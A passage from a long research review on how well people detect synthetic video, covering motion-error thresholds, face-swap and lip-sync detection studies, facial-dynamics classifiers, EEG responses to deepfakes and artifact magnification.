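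Tests with point-light films may therefore underestimate how well people would spot the same faults in ordinary video. McDonnell also cites a 2007 experiment by Chaminade and colleagues, in which people were less likely to call a movement biological the more human the character looked. That could be only a change in response bias, with viewers holding human-looking figures to a higher standard.

The part of the body where an error occurs matters at least as much as the error's size. In an experiment by Hodgins, Jörg and colleagues (2010), summarised in *Eye-tracktive*, participants saw pairs of virtual actors and said which was more convincing. They always reacted badly to faults in the face, but mostly missed large changes to the movement of other body parts. *Eye-tracktive* also summarises an experiment in which people searching for duplicates among realistic figures looked mainly at heads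 and upper bodies and almost never at legs. A generator might well make an error like the mayor's sliding boots, but viewers are unlikely to be looking there.

### Does movement make a nearly human figure look worse?

In 1970 the robotics professor Masahiro Mori proposed that robots become more appealing as they look more human, until they look so human that small imperfections unsettle people. This drop in appeal is called the uncanny valley. If faulty movement causes the same reaction, viewers might feel that something is wrong with a synthetic person without being able to say what.

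The most direct evidence comes from *Render me real?* (McDonnell, Breidt and Bülthoff, 2012), which showed people the same virtual human in styles ranging from abstract to realistic. Participants rated the characters as stills and in motion, with and without deliberate movement errors. McDonnell reports that most of what people used to rate a character was already in the still image. Movement changed only how familiar and appealing the characters seemed, and made the unappealing ones worse. People found movement errors more unpleasant on human-looking characters than on cartoons.

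That supports the narrow claim that bad movement reduces the appeal of a human-looking face more than that of a cartoon. It is weaker evidence for an uncanny valley, because participants often rated the most realistic character as highly as the cartoons, and the least appealing characters were in the middle of the realism scale. Bodies seem to matter less than faces here too. In another of McDonnell's experiments, a zombie with its face and hands blurred provoked no special dislike once it moved like a real actor.

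In *Unpleasantness of animated characters corresponds to increased viewer attention to faces*, Carter, Mahler and Hodgins (2013) tracked viewers' eyes and found that they looked longer at the faces of characters they rated as unpleasant. This correlation doesn't show whether the characters' movement caused the dislike.

Disliking a character is also different from detecting that it is synthetic. Participants in these studies could see that most of the characters were animated, and nobody asked them to tell real footage from synthetic. In the closest test, participants judged whether people were lying from recordings of them and from animated copies of those recordings. The drawing style did not change how often participants believed what they heard. Vague unease may therefore do little to protect viewers from false messages.

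### Staying below the threshold

Synthetic video can fool people without following the laws of motion exactly, as long as its errors are too small for them to notice. In the experiments above, people missed considerable errors, especially in the movement of bodies and light objects and in anything away from the centre of attention. Most participants knew what kind of error to look for, so casual viewers would presumably miss even larger ones.

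"Smaller than the threshold" does not mean invisible, though. O'Sullivan and colleagues assumed that acceptance falls off along a bell curve as an error grows. Written in terms of the threshold X, the chance that a viewer accepts an error of size x is then

p(x) = 2^(−(x/X)²)

If the threshold for noticing a delayed bounce is 60 milliseconds, a viewer would accept a 30-millisecond delay 84% of the time and a 120-millisecond delay only 6% of the time. A long clip can contain many such errors. If a viewer judged each one independently, the chance of accepting n errors of size x would be p(x)ⁿ, so ten errors at half the threshold would all pass only 18% of the time. For the whole clip to pass half the time, each error could be no larger than the threshold divided by √n, which is about a third of the threshold for ten errors and a tenth for a hundred.

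This calculation overestimates how well viewers tell real video from synthetic, because it assumes that they attend to every error and accept every flawless clip. Harrison and colleagues found that attending to one thing raises the threshold for noticing another, and Shykula and colleagues' volunteers called 24% of genuine videos fake. Still, the calculation suggests that, at the same error rate, a generator could fool viewers in a two-second shot but not in a long one.

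The thresholds come mostly from small groups watching simple or dated animation, and no experiment above used generated video. The thresholds also apply only to errors of degree, such as a late reaction or a short forearm. Staircase procedures can't measure how often viewers would miss a different kind of error, such as a walker growing a third leg.

The threshold also depends on the viewer. Harrison and colleagues' observers were about four times as sensitive when they knew what to expect, could concentrate on it and got feedback, so a patient analyst may catch a clip that fooled a casual audience. Software isn't limited by attention, and a program that measured the mayor's forearm in every frame could in principle find a change too small for any viewer to see.

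## How well people detect face swaps and lip-synced video

A face swap avoids most of the errors that the animation studies measured, because a real person supplied the movement. If a forger put the mayor's face on an actor wading through a real flood, her boots would grip the road and her forearm would keep its length. Viewers would have to find the fault in the face or at its edge. Since 2020, researchers have been testing whether viewers can do this, and most of the early results depend on one collection of fakes.

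That collection, which holds 104,500 fakes made from recordings of 960 people, comes from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest in 2019 and 2020 to build the most accurate detectors. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) lists seven techniques used to make the fakes in its tests, including several face-swapping programs and a model that animates talking heads. The clips last ten seconds and show unknown people saying uncontroversial things in plain settings, so context gives viewers little help.

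### Three tests on the same collection

For *Deepfake detection*, Korshunov and Marcel (2020) picked 60 of these fakes by hand and sorted them into five grades by how easy they were to spot. Sixty people who worked at one research institute each watched 40 clips, drawn from the fakes and their 60 originals, and answered "real", "fake" or "I do not know". They caught 71.1% of the "easy" fakes but only 24.5% of the best-made ones. Viewers had help, since they had seen sample fakes beforehand and had a close-up of the face next to each clip.

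*Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) tested 210 online participants on 16 clips from a pool of 3,000 that detectors had particular trouble classifying. Each clip had a real and a fake version, and each participant saw one of the two. Participants were right 57.6% of the time.

Groh and colleagues chose 50 clips, half of them fake, at random from the contest's test videos. The 304 people they recruited were right 66% of the time. More than 9,000 others found the test website on their own between November 2020 and January 2021, and they scored 69%.

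| | Fakes | Fakes called fake | Real clips called real | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korshunov and Marcel | best-made | 24.5% | 82.2% | at least 0.23 |
| Korshunov and Marcel | "easy" | 71.1% | 82.2% | at least 1.48 |
| Köbis and colleagues | hard for detectors | 40% | 75% | 0.48 |
| Groh and colleagues (recruits) | random sample | 57% | 75% | at least 0.85 |

Köbis and colleagues calculated their own d′. The other d′ values pool all viewers' answers as if they came from one person. They are minimums, because some viewers who didn't call a real clip real were undecided rather than wrong.

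All three groups did about equally well on genuine clips. They differed in how many fakes they caught, probably because the researchers chose the fakes in different ways. Every fake came from the same contest, so better generators can't explain the difference. The 57.6% figure mostly reflects the choice of 16 clips, so it is a poor estimate of the human detection rate in general.

Fakes are easier to spot beside the original. Groh and colleagues also showed 5,524 visitors fakes beside their originals, and for half of the 56 pairs, more than 83% of people picked the fake. Among visitors who judged at least ten pairs, 82% were right more often than the contest's winning detector, which had scored 65% on its test videos. But the detector had the harder task of judging clips one at a time. On the 50 single clips, it was right 80% of the time and beat most people.

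### The lean towards "real"

Köbis and colleagues told viewers that half the clips were fake. The viewers still called 67.4% of the clips authentic, and 14 of the 210 viewers called every clip authentic. Their average response bias (c) was +0.52, which indicates a strong reluctance to answer "fake". They may have carried over a habit from everyday viewing, where nearly all video is genuine.

This lean can change during a test. Groh and colleagues' recruits became 0.9% more likely to answer "fake" with each further clip. By the last of their 20 clips, they were about 18% better at catching fakes and about 18% worse at recognising real videos. Their overall accuracy had not changed, although their results on fakes alone would have suggested that they were learning.

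Trying to motivate people didn't make them more accurate. Köbis and colleagues offered one group £3 for a correct answer on a randomly chosen clip and had another read about the harm deepfakes can do. Both groups, and a third given neither, got about 9 of the 16 clips right. Most people in all three had already rated themselves highly motivated, so there was little room to raise their motivation.

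The same viewers were overconfident. On average, they gave themselves about a 78% chance of being right on each clip, 20 points above their actual accuracy. The scale exaggerates this gap a little because it didn't allow answers below 50%. However, they also overestimated their total score when a bonus depended on estimating it correctly.

### Upside-down, split and partly hidden faces

Groh and colleagues tested whether people detect fakes with the same specialised processing they use to recognise faces. They turned some clips upside down, split the faces horizontally so the halves no longer lined up, or put a black bar over the eyes. They scored each answer by how confident the viewer was in the right response. Recruits averaged 65.5% on normal clips, and their scores fell by 4.3 points when the clip was upside down, 4.4 when the eyes were covered and 6.1 when the face was split. Guessing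 would give 50%, so they lost between a quarter and two-fifths of their advantage over chance. The website's visitors lost similar amounts.

Recruits lost the most points when the face was split, which suggests that they judge the face as a whole. The winning detector probably relied on different evidence, because it lost 12 points on upside-down clips and nothing measurable on the others.

The drop in accuracy on upside-down clips does not show whether viewers were using movement. Turning a clip upside down keeps every flicker and jump, so viewers who looked only for those should have done just as well. But people are also worse at recognising upside-down walkers made of moving dots. If the same is true of faces, viewers may have misread how the face moved, how it looked or both. Recruits did no worse on upside-down fakes but 9.1 points worse on upside-down real clips, presumably because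 genuine faces looked strange that way.

Flicker is the clearest sign of a motion cue in this experiment. In clips the researchers labelled by hand, recruits were 24.2 points more accurate at detecting a fake when the face flickered. A face can flicker even when the person moves naturally. The 24.2-point gap is a correlation across a small set of clips, and the fakes that flickered may have had other visible faults. Poor picture quality made clips harder to judge. The recruits' averaged answers were right for 29 of 36 clear clips but only 8 of 14 grainy, blurry or dark ones.

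### Lip-synced fakes

Lip-syncing changes less of the picture than face swapping does, and researchers have tested it less often. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviews studies up to December 2023 and cites one that compared the two directly. Its participants correctly identified 91.3% of face swaps, 52.6% of lip-synced videos and 78.6% of real ones. They could partly tell lip-synced videos from real ones, since they called at most 21.4% of real videos fake. Several studies in the review found that lip-synced fakes are easier to catch when the mouth moves unnaturally or out of step with the speech.

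Groh and colleagues added fakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin to their test. Their detector gave the two clips a 2% and an 8% chance of being fake, and they suggest it failed because it had learned from face swaps rather than lip-synced video. Before seeing those estimates, 56% of viewers caught the fake Kim and 70% caught the fake Putin. After seeing them, 34% and 55% did. Viewers may have done better than the detector because they could use context, such as whether either man would give this speech in English.

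Splitting Putin's face reduced accuracy by 20.7 points, far more than for the ordinary clips. Viewers may need to see the generated mouth and the recorded eyes in their normal places to notice that they don't belong together, but one clip is not enough to establish that.

None of these figures covers current lip-sync models such as KeySync, which fooled many of Segna and colleagues' viewers in 2026.

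### Averaging the studies

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, covering fake audio, images, text and video. For video, average accuracy was 57.31% across 26 results, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.80% to 66.57%. Because the interval includes 50%, Diel and colleagues concluded that people did not detect fake video significantly better than chance.

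That conclusion doesn't necessarily mean that people in general are guessing. Köbis and colleagues' 210 viewers had almost exactly the same average, 57.6%, and were clearly better than chance. Pooling more people should make an estimate more precise, so an interval nearly 19 points wide probably means that results differed between studies. If viewers caught most fakes in one study and few in another, the average may not describe any particular set of videos.

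Diel and colleagues also report odds ratios, which they convert into a 40% chance of detecting a fake video and describe as below chance. The 40% looks like a hit rate, and it matches the 40% of fakes that viewers caught in Köbis and colleagues' study. Those viewers called only 25% of real clips fake, so they could tell real from fake to some extent.

Somoray and colleagues did not pool the 40 studies they reviewed because the designs and measures differed too much. In the studies that asked people directly whether a clip was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.43%, across fakes of different ages and quality.

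Diel and colleagues included only studies of "high-quality" deepfakes, but the best fakes of 2019 would not count as high-quality by 2024 standards. The pooled figure therefore can't show whether detection is getting harder, and it leaves out anything published since October 2024. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, showed 271 people silent five-second clips from seven methods published between 2021 and 2024. One of them, VASA-1, generates a talking face with expressions and head movements from an audio track. People did poorly on the best of these fakes. Real videos made up only an eighth of the pool, so overall accuracy in this test would depend mostly on how readily viewers answered "fake".

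### Viewers without a warning

Almost everyone in the studies so far knew that some clips were fake. Lewis and colleagues' 2023 experiment, with 1,093 people in the UK, is the best-known test of people who didn't know. All participants first watched a one-minute interview with Tom Cruise to learn how he looks and speaks. As the first section described, people who then saw a face swap of him without a warning were no more likely to report anything odd than people who saw only real clips. In the group that was warned, nearly half picked more than one video as fake, although only one was. Neither familiarity with Cruise nor confidence in spotting fakes predicted who got it right.

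Lewis and colleagues also give a formula for how much a viewer's suspicion is worth. If π is the probability that a video is fake before anyone watches it, and H and F are the hit and false alarm rates, then the probability that a video is fake once a viewer believes it to be is

P = Hπ / (Hπ + F(1 − π))

Groh and colleagues' recruits called 57% of fake videos and about 25% of real ones fake. At those rates, if half of all videos are fake, as in a typical experiment, 70% of the videos people call fake really are fake. If one video in a hundred is fake, that share falls to about 2%, so a person who applied the same standard to a social media feed would be wrong nearly every time they called something fake. This may be one reason why people lean towards "real" outside the laboratory.

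Unwarned viewers in Lovato and colleagues' study were 51% accurate, compared with 66% for Groh and colleagues' recruits. A warning does not explain the whole gap, because Lovato and colleagues' participants answered from memory, while Groh and colleagues' could spend as long as they liked on each clip.

Viewers notice poor fakes even without a warning. Somoray and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wöhler and colleagues asked people to comment on the quality of videos. Participants reported visible faults in 83.49% of low-quality face swaps and 44.44% of high-quality ones. The Cruise fake was unusually polished, so Lewis and colleagues' result probably applies more to the best fakes than to ordinary ones.

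Becker and colleagues' 2024 study bears more directly on movement. They showed 93 unsuspecting people faces changing from a neutral expression to an emotional one, in three versions: a real recording, a deepfake that copied another actor's recorded movement, and a morph, in which software blended two photographs at a steady rate. Participants saw the deepfakes and the recordings as similar but found the morphs less natural. Many of the same people who noticed artificial movement therefore seem to have accepted real movement on a synthetic face. The clips lasted 1.2 seconds and showed only a posed expression, so viewers had little chance to notice other faults.

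### Phone footage of everyday activity

Most test videos show a well-lit person facing the camera. In early 2025, a US judge asked three researchers at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood, and they put two other people's faces on footage he had sent. The camera moved and zoomed, and his face was partly hidden whenever he brought the axe down. Detectors failed on the result, and human observers also found the fakery hard to detect.

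Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) then ran a larger comparison in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, testing 200 people and 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. One set, with fakes made by ten techniques, came from DF40, a standard collection based on YouTube videos. For the other, CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing scripted activities such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers used five publicly available face-swapping models to make the fakes. For each set, 100 people judged 60 clips each.

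| Average accuracy | DF40 | CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.743 | 0.784 |
| Detectors | 0.610 | 0.537 |

People beat detectors on both sets, and by a wider margin on the home videos. This may be because a person moving around a room gives viewers more cues than a talking head does. People know how bodies move, while most detectors learned from footage of faces.

The fakes are all face swaps, which counts against this explanation. The arm that lifts the cup moves the same way in the real video and the fake, so viewers can't use its movement to tell them apart. Body movement could help only indirectly, for example if the new face slips when the head turns or a hand passes in front of it.

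The effect of face size also suggests that seeing more of the body wasn't what helped viewers. Clips with small faces usually show more of the body, but on DF40, viewers' accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest. The trend was weaker on CharadesDF. Exaggerated expressions made people slightly less accurate on the home videos, and neither head angle nor anything covering the face had a reliable effect. However, Postiglione and colleagues measured 20 features of the picture and none of movement, so they can't rule out that viewers noticed a face slipping.

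People scored only 4.1 points higher on the home videos, and the two sets of videos had different viewers and fakes made with different programs. Detectors scored 7.3 points lower on the home videos, which accounts for most of the wider gap between people and detectors. Postiglione and colleagues attribute the detectors' poor results to footage unlike their training data. A simpler explanation for people's higher score is that the five face-swapping models used on the home videos left more visible faults than the ten techniques in DF40.

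Combining people's answers made a far bigger difference to accuracy than the type of video did. Each clip had about six human ratings, and a weighted average of them was right 89.0% of the time on DF40 and 92.8% on CharadesDF. Most of the average's confident errors were fakes judged to be real (14 of 19 on DF40 and all 8 on CharadesDF).

### All the cues at once

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that people did no better than chance on still images of fake faces but did better than a detector on fake videos. They suggest that motion and consistency over time helped the viewers. This is plausible, but the stills and the videos came from separate studies, and the stills may have been better fakes. A ten-second video at 25 frames a second also gives viewers 250 stills in which to spot a smeared tooth or a blurred jawline, without needing to notice movement.

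Most experiments on manipulated faces don't show whether people are responding to movement or to other cues. Of the 30 papers that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, 22 used video with sound and only three used video alone. Hasan and colleagues removed the sound, but viewers could still see skin texture, lighting and the edge of the mask as well as movement. Covering the eyes or turning the picture upside down changes both the face's appearance and its visible movement.

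Clip length gives a weak hint about whether people use motion to spot fakes. Becker and colleagues cite another result from Wöhler and colleagues, in which cutting longer fakes down to three seconds did not affect how well people recognised the manipulation. If viewers were gradually collecting small errors of movement, the longer versions should have been easier. The result fits better with a fault that is visible almost at once, such as a blurred face, though a constantly flickering face would fit too. Testing which explanation is right requires clips that keep a fake's facial movement but remove its appearance.

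## Experiments that isolate facial movement in deepfakes

In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026) used point-light films of faces to test whether people can spot a face swap from movement alone. They turned ten-second clips, half genuine and half face-swapped, into moving dots, which removed the skin, the lighting and the edges of the swapped region.

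Murphy and colleagues recruited 89 viewers from a university, who took part for course credit and were 20 years old on average. After four practice clips, each viewer watched 20 real and 20 fake clips in random order, rating each one after watching it on a slider from 0 (real) to 100 (fake). Ratings of 50 or more counted as "fake".

The viewers were right 50.5% of the time. If all 3,560 answers were independent, the margin of error would be under two percentage points, so these viewers had almost no ability to tell these clips apart. The test included only 20 fakes, and a different set could have given a different result.

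This is roughly what we would expect if a face swap keeps the original movement. But a swap might still disturb the movement in ways people can't see, so Murphy and colleagues also used software to look for traces.

### Measuring the timing of a face

The face-tracking program OpenFace estimated the activity of 17 facial muscle actions in every frame, such as pulling up the corners of the lips or raising the inner brows. Murphy and colleagues rescaled each clip so that overall strength of movement would not matter. They then found three groups of actions that rise and fall together: a smile with raised cheeks, a tightening of the chin and lips, and a raising of the brows. These patterns accounted for 42% of the variation in the recordings.

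The researchers chose one facial action to represent each of the three patterns (lip corners, chin and inner brows) and calculated 37 measures of its timing. A selection program kept eight of the 111 measures as useful for telling real clips from fakes.

| What the measure captures | Where it helped |
|---|---|
| Smoothness: how well the change in one frame predicts the change in the next | Speed of mouth movement; acceleration of mouth and brow |
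| Rhythm: how strongly a change depends on those several frames earlier | Speed of chin and brow movement; acceleration of mouth |
| Sudden shifts in the usual level of activity | Mouth |
| Alternation between busy and quiet periods | Mouth |

"Speed" here means the change in a muscle action's strength from one frame to the next, and "acceleration" means the change in that speed. The simplest smoothness measure is the correlation between each speed v and the one that follows it:

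r₁ = Σ(vₜ − v̄)(vₜ₊₁ − v̄) / Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

Suppose a smile builds up over six frames in steps of 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the steps (r₁) is +0.25. If the steps come in the order 3, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 2, the smile reaches the same strength in the same time, but r₁ falls to −0.75 because fast and slow steps alternate. Six frames of film last a quarter of a second, so a person might well see no difference.

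The amount of movement was no help. Fast-changing frames made up 18.13% of the real clips and 17.80% of the fakes.

Murphy and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 370 clips and tested it on 94 others. It classified 66.0% of the test clips correctly (95% confidence interval 56.0% to 74.8%). It caught 72.3% of the fakes and recognised 59.6% of the real clips, which gives a d′ of about 0.84. A simpler model that adds up the eight measures with fixed weights reached only 56.4%, which is not significantly better than guessing. There seems to be no simple rule to teach viewers, such as "fake mouths are jerkier".

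Some of the signal may not come from movement. OpenFace estimated muscle activity from the full image, so a flicker in the synthetic skin could register as a twitch. Murphy and colleagues averaged each signal over four frames. This would reduce the problem but also hide real jitter that lasts less than about a sixth of a second.

### Emotional and neutral clips

The classifier did better on clips labelled happy, laughing, angry or disgusted than on clips labelled serious or without an emotion label.

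| | Emotional clips (58) | Other clips (36) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.4% | 55.6% |
| Fakes called fake | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Real clips called real | 79.3% | 27.8% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.22 | 0.38 |

On the clips without a labelled emotion, the classifier called nearly everything fake, including 13 of the 18 real clips. Murphy and colleagues suggest that face-swapping software has difficulty reproducing how closely muscles coordinate in an emotional expression. The difference in accuracy between emotional and other clips was not statistically significant (p = .119). They calculate that a test of this size had only a 38.5% chance of detecting such a difference and that about 130 clips of each type would be needed. When they retrained the classifier on equal numbers of each type, the gap shrank from 16.9 to 8.9 points.

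They also trained a classifier on real clips to recognise whether an expression was positive, neutral or negative. It was right for 28 of the 47 real test clips and 24 of the 47 fakes. The drop seemed largest for negative expressions, where it recognised 6 of the 12 real clips and 3 of the 12 fakes. In a second analysis with more training data, it recognised a quarter of the negative expressions in both sets, but its overall accuracy was still 6.4 percentage points lower on fakes. Face swapping may well make emotional expressions slightly harder to recognise, but the evidence that it affects negative ones most is very weak.

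Viewers of full video notice only some of this damage. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Wöhler and colleagues in which people were worse at recognising disgust in face swaps than in the original clips. Disgust, surprise and cluelessness also seemed less intense to them on the swapped faces. They perceived happiness, fear, sadness and anger much the same in both.

### Why agreement did not mean a shared strategy

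The classifier was right on 22 of the 40 clips that the viewers judged (55.0%). Coin flips would do at least that well about a third of the time, so there is no good evidence that it beat people on the same clips. Its score may have been lower partly because 24 of the 40 clips had no labelled emotion.

Murphy and colleagues then compared the classifier's answer for each clip with the viewers' majority answer. The two matched for 13 of the 16 emotional clips, which was just statistically significant (p = .044). They matched for 13 of the other 24 clips, which is about what chance would produce.

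Matching answers could mean that people and software use the same cues, but they don't have to. Two judges who both call lively faces fake will often agree, even if one looks at the mouth and the other at the brows, and even if liveliness says nothing about whether a clip is genuine. Murphy and colleagues checked for a shared strategy in three ways:

- They looked at whether viewers did better on clips where the classifier's two most useful measures, the rhythms of chin and brow movement, took particular values. They did not.
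- They searched for timing measures that predicted the viewers' answers and found 34, only four of which were among the classifier's eight. The viewers' answers went more with unpredictable movement and with patterns that stretched over longer parts of the clip, whereas the classifier used short-term regularities.
- They tested whether the same clips fooled both and found no significant link (p = .205).

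The first result is the most direct evidence that people were not using the classifier's cues. The comparison of 34 measures with eight is less convincing, because the 34 came from thousands of answers about 40 clips and the eight came from 370 different clips. A model built on the 34 measures also predicted viewers' answers poorly, with 59.7% accuracy for a new person and 56.9% for a new clip.

The third check adds little, because a non-significant result from only 40 clips can't show that different clips fooled the person and the program. The two gave the same answer on 26 of the clips, and since only two answers were possible, they were either both right or both wrong on each of those.

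Murphy and colleagues conclude that people and software could complement each other. That may be true for full video, but viewers who score 50.5% on dots would add little to a joint decision about them.

### How far the dot result reaches

All the fakes came from one program, an early open-source face swapper, and from one collection that Google released. Newer programs may preserve the timing of facial movements better, or disturb it in other ways. The researchers also had to drop clips that OpenFace tracked badly, including whole scenes of people walking towards the camera, so they trained and tested the classifier mostly on easy views of a face.

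Dots on facial landmarks don't capture how skin wrinkles and stretches or how cheeks bulge when a person speaks or smiles. Viewers of the full clip see this movement, and a face swap has to generate it. Murphy and colleagues report no comparison group that watched the same clips in full, so we can't tell from their result how much of a viewer's usual accuracy depends on appearance. The viewers were also young students, and older people might do worse, since accuracy on some walker displays falls with age.

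The test also used the kind of fake in which movement is least likely to be wrong. Dots made from a portrait animated by a program from an audio track would better test whether people can spot generated facial movement. Murphy and colleagues recommend testing reenactment and fully synthesised faces, but to measure movement rather than to test viewers.

### Still faces against moving ones

If movement helps viewers, they should do better on video than on still pictures, as undergraduates did in the two studies by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues. The AUC in the table is the probability that a viewer rates a randomly chosen real item as more real than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

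| | Still faces | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 2,203 | 1,901 |
| Items per viewer | 100 real, 100 fake | 35 real, 35 fake |
| Real items called real | 67% | 75% |
| Fakes called fake | 31% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 49% | 63% |
| AUC | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The videos were clearly easier to judge than the still pictures. About half the viewers watched them without sound, so audio can't account for all of the gap. But the two studies used different kinds of fakes. Nvidia's StyleGAN2 generator produced every face in the fake stills, so they had no join between a new face and an old head. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also removed stills with visible warping.

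The fake videos were altered footage from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The researchers chose clips with good light and sound and a single person facing the camera, but their listed criteria did not exclude clips with visible faults. The 63% result is similar to those of earlier tests on that collection. Viewers also used a different rating scale in each study, which Pehlivanoglu and colleagues acknowledge makes the two harder to compare.

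Software showed the reverse pattern, with the better detector scoring 97% on the stills and 49% on the videos. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues credit motion with helping people partly because of this contrast. A simpler explanation for the software's drop is that they deliberately chose video detectors that had never trained on that collection.

A cleaner experiment would show the same fakes to three groups. One would watch the clips, another would see single frames, and a third would see all the frames in shuffled order. If the first group did better than the third, viewers must be using movement, because shuffling doesn't change how any frame looks.

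### The motion advantage in recognising faces

Research on face recognition has already compared moving and still pictures from the same footage. In Sexton, Butcher and Reay's *Facial Motion Enhances Face Recognition and Guides Visual Attention* (2026), 49 people tried to identify 60 famous faces, half from two-second interview clips and half from single frames of such clips. They recognised more of the moving faces. So did 14 people with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces. Psychologists call this benefit the motion advantage, and there are three main explanations for it:

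- Each person has a characteristic way of smiling, speaking and moving their head, which helps others recognise them.
- Movement helps people build a better mental model of an unfamiliar face's shape.
- Expressions and speech draw attention to the eyes, nose and mouth, which are the most useful parts for telling people apart.

Sexton and colleagues describe an experiment by Hill and Johnston in which people learned patterns of facial movement and could still tell identities apart when the researchers applied those patterns to an average head. Rigid head movement, such as nodding, was enough on its own. So people who know the supposed subject of a face swap might notice unfamiliar nods as well as an unfamiliar walk.

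For familiar faces, though, movement helps mostly when the picture is poor. Sexton and colleagues blurred their images and removed the colour, partly because viewers would otherwise have recognised nearly everyone. Pilz and Thornton similarly found that movement mattered only when the face was ambiguous. Mannerisms should help most in blurry clips, but blur also hides some of the faults of a fake.

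If the third explanation is right, facial movement may help the forger. When the face moved, participants looked proportionally more at the eyes, nose and mouth, and less at the forehead, cheeks, chin and hair, where the edge of a swapped face usually runs. But someone watching the mouth closely can more easily notice bad lip movement. Recognising a celebrity is also a different task from judging whether a clip is genuine, and nobody in these experiments looked for fakes.

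### Brain responses that viewers do not report

Some researchers suspect that the brain registers false movement even when a viewer doesn't report noticing it. Much of this work began because real recordings are hard to standardise. Psychologists who study emotion often use morphs between two photographs instead, and Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether deepfakes would be a better substitute.

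The deepfakes in their 2024 experiment replaced the whole head and hair, not just the inner face, so there was no mask edge to notice. The unsuspecting viewers rated how strong and how genuine each expression was. For each rating, the data favoured "no difference" between deepfakes and recordings over "some difference" by roughly 8 to 1.

Afterwards, viewers complained about the movement in the morphs, calling them "morphed" or "jagged". Their complaints about the deepfakes were mostly about appearance, citing a filter, high contrast or odd lighting. A few also called the genuine recordings computer-generated.

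Becker, Conduit and colleagues (2024) then used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *EEG correlates of static and dynamic face perception*, people viewed photographs, recordings and morphs of happy and fearful faces, but no deepfakes. Morphs produced a larger N400, a wave that grows when something violates expectations, and a smaller late positive potential, which the researchers link to how socially important a face seems. Recordings produced more slow delta activity at the front of the head than photographs or morphs.

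Becker presented *Deepfake emotional expressions trigger the uncanny valley brain response* at a seminar in April 2025 and reported that viewers could not consciously tell deepfakes from recordings. Most brain responses to the two were similar, but the deepfakes still triggered the expectation-violation response. Becker interprets this as an unconscious sensitivity to natural facial motion.

Evidence from the same talk complicates that interpretation. Becker proposes frontal delta activity as the marker of natural facial movement, and it was high for both recordings and deepfakes and low for photographs and morphs. By this marker, the brain treated the deepfakes' movement as natural, which makes sense because a real actor had supplied it. The surprise response could then be a reaction to the contrast and lighting that viewers had mentioned in the earlier experiment, or to a face whose shape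 did not suit its movement. The seminar abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how large the response was.

Researchers at Tilburg University found that viewers' brains responded differently to deepfakes and real people even when the two were matched for movement. In *EEG Evidence for Differentiating Deepfake and Human Speakers*, a conference poster, 30 adults watched short everyday stories told by either a human or a deepfake. Some differences appeared in the earliest responses to a face. Motion is unlikely to have caused them because the movement was matched, although no match is perfect. The abstract does not report whether the viewers recognised the deepfakes, so it is unclear whether their brains responded to a difference they did not notice.

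Evidence from still images suggests that such brain signals are faint and do not always act as a warning. In the University of Sydney's *Your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you* (2022), psychologist Thomas Carlson reports that brain activity separated real from fake images with 54% accuracy, which is statistically reliable but only four percentage points above chance.

Washburn, Lin and colleagues (*When fakes feel real*, 2026) scanned the brains of younger and older adults while they rated StyleGAN2 faces and real photographs. Both age groups rated the fakes as more real than the photographs, and the effect was stronger in the older group. The anterior insula, which helps to flag untrustworthy faces, responded less to the fakes than to the photographs, a difference that favors accepting the fakes. The faces did not move, so the result can't rule out that the brain produces a warning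 signal for unnatural movement.

A brain response that viewers don't notice would also be of little use to someone scrolling through a feed. Researchers usually average EEG signals over many trials to find such differences, and a viewer has no access to that average. In Nartker and colleagues' experiment, people who said they had missed the red line could still use some of what they had seen when forced to choose. But Murphy and colleagues' viewers had to choose between real and fake 40 times, and their answers showed no sign of hidden knowledge about the movement.

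### Exaggerating the faults

Amplifying faults that are too faint to notice should help people spot deepfakes. In *Deepfake Caricatures*, Fosco, Josephs and colleagues (2022) built software that finds suspicious parts of a video and exaggerates the distortions there. The altered video is meant to show people that something is wrong, whereas most detectors give only a verdict. They found that it improved human detection. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, report that magnified faults made viewers more accurate and more confident.

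These magnification experiments suggest that viewers often fail to spot ordinary deepfakes because the faults are hard to see, and that they recognize the faults as signs of a fake once they are large enough. But magnification can enlarge both a smeared tooth and a trembling jaw, so the experiments don't show how much the faults lie in movement rather than appearance.

Magnification is most valuable when viewing conditions are poor. In Josephs, Fosco and Oliva's *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, people were worse at detecting deepfakes when fakes were rare, clips were short, video quality was low or something else demanded their attention. All four conditions are common on social media. Magnification also depends on the software. If it misses a fake or magnifies the wrong area, the viewer gets no useful warning, and amplified noise in a genuine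 clip could make a real person look synthetic.

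## How well people detect fully generated video

Viewers in most tests catch only a little over half of fully generated clips, even though these should be easier to catch than face swaps. The model has to generate the walk, the gestures and the swing of a coat as well as the skin and the light, and nothing comes from a camera except, in some image-to-video clips, the first frame.

Shykula and colleagues ran the most useful test because the same people judged both generated clips and older kinds of fakes in one sitting.

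### One group of viewers, three collections

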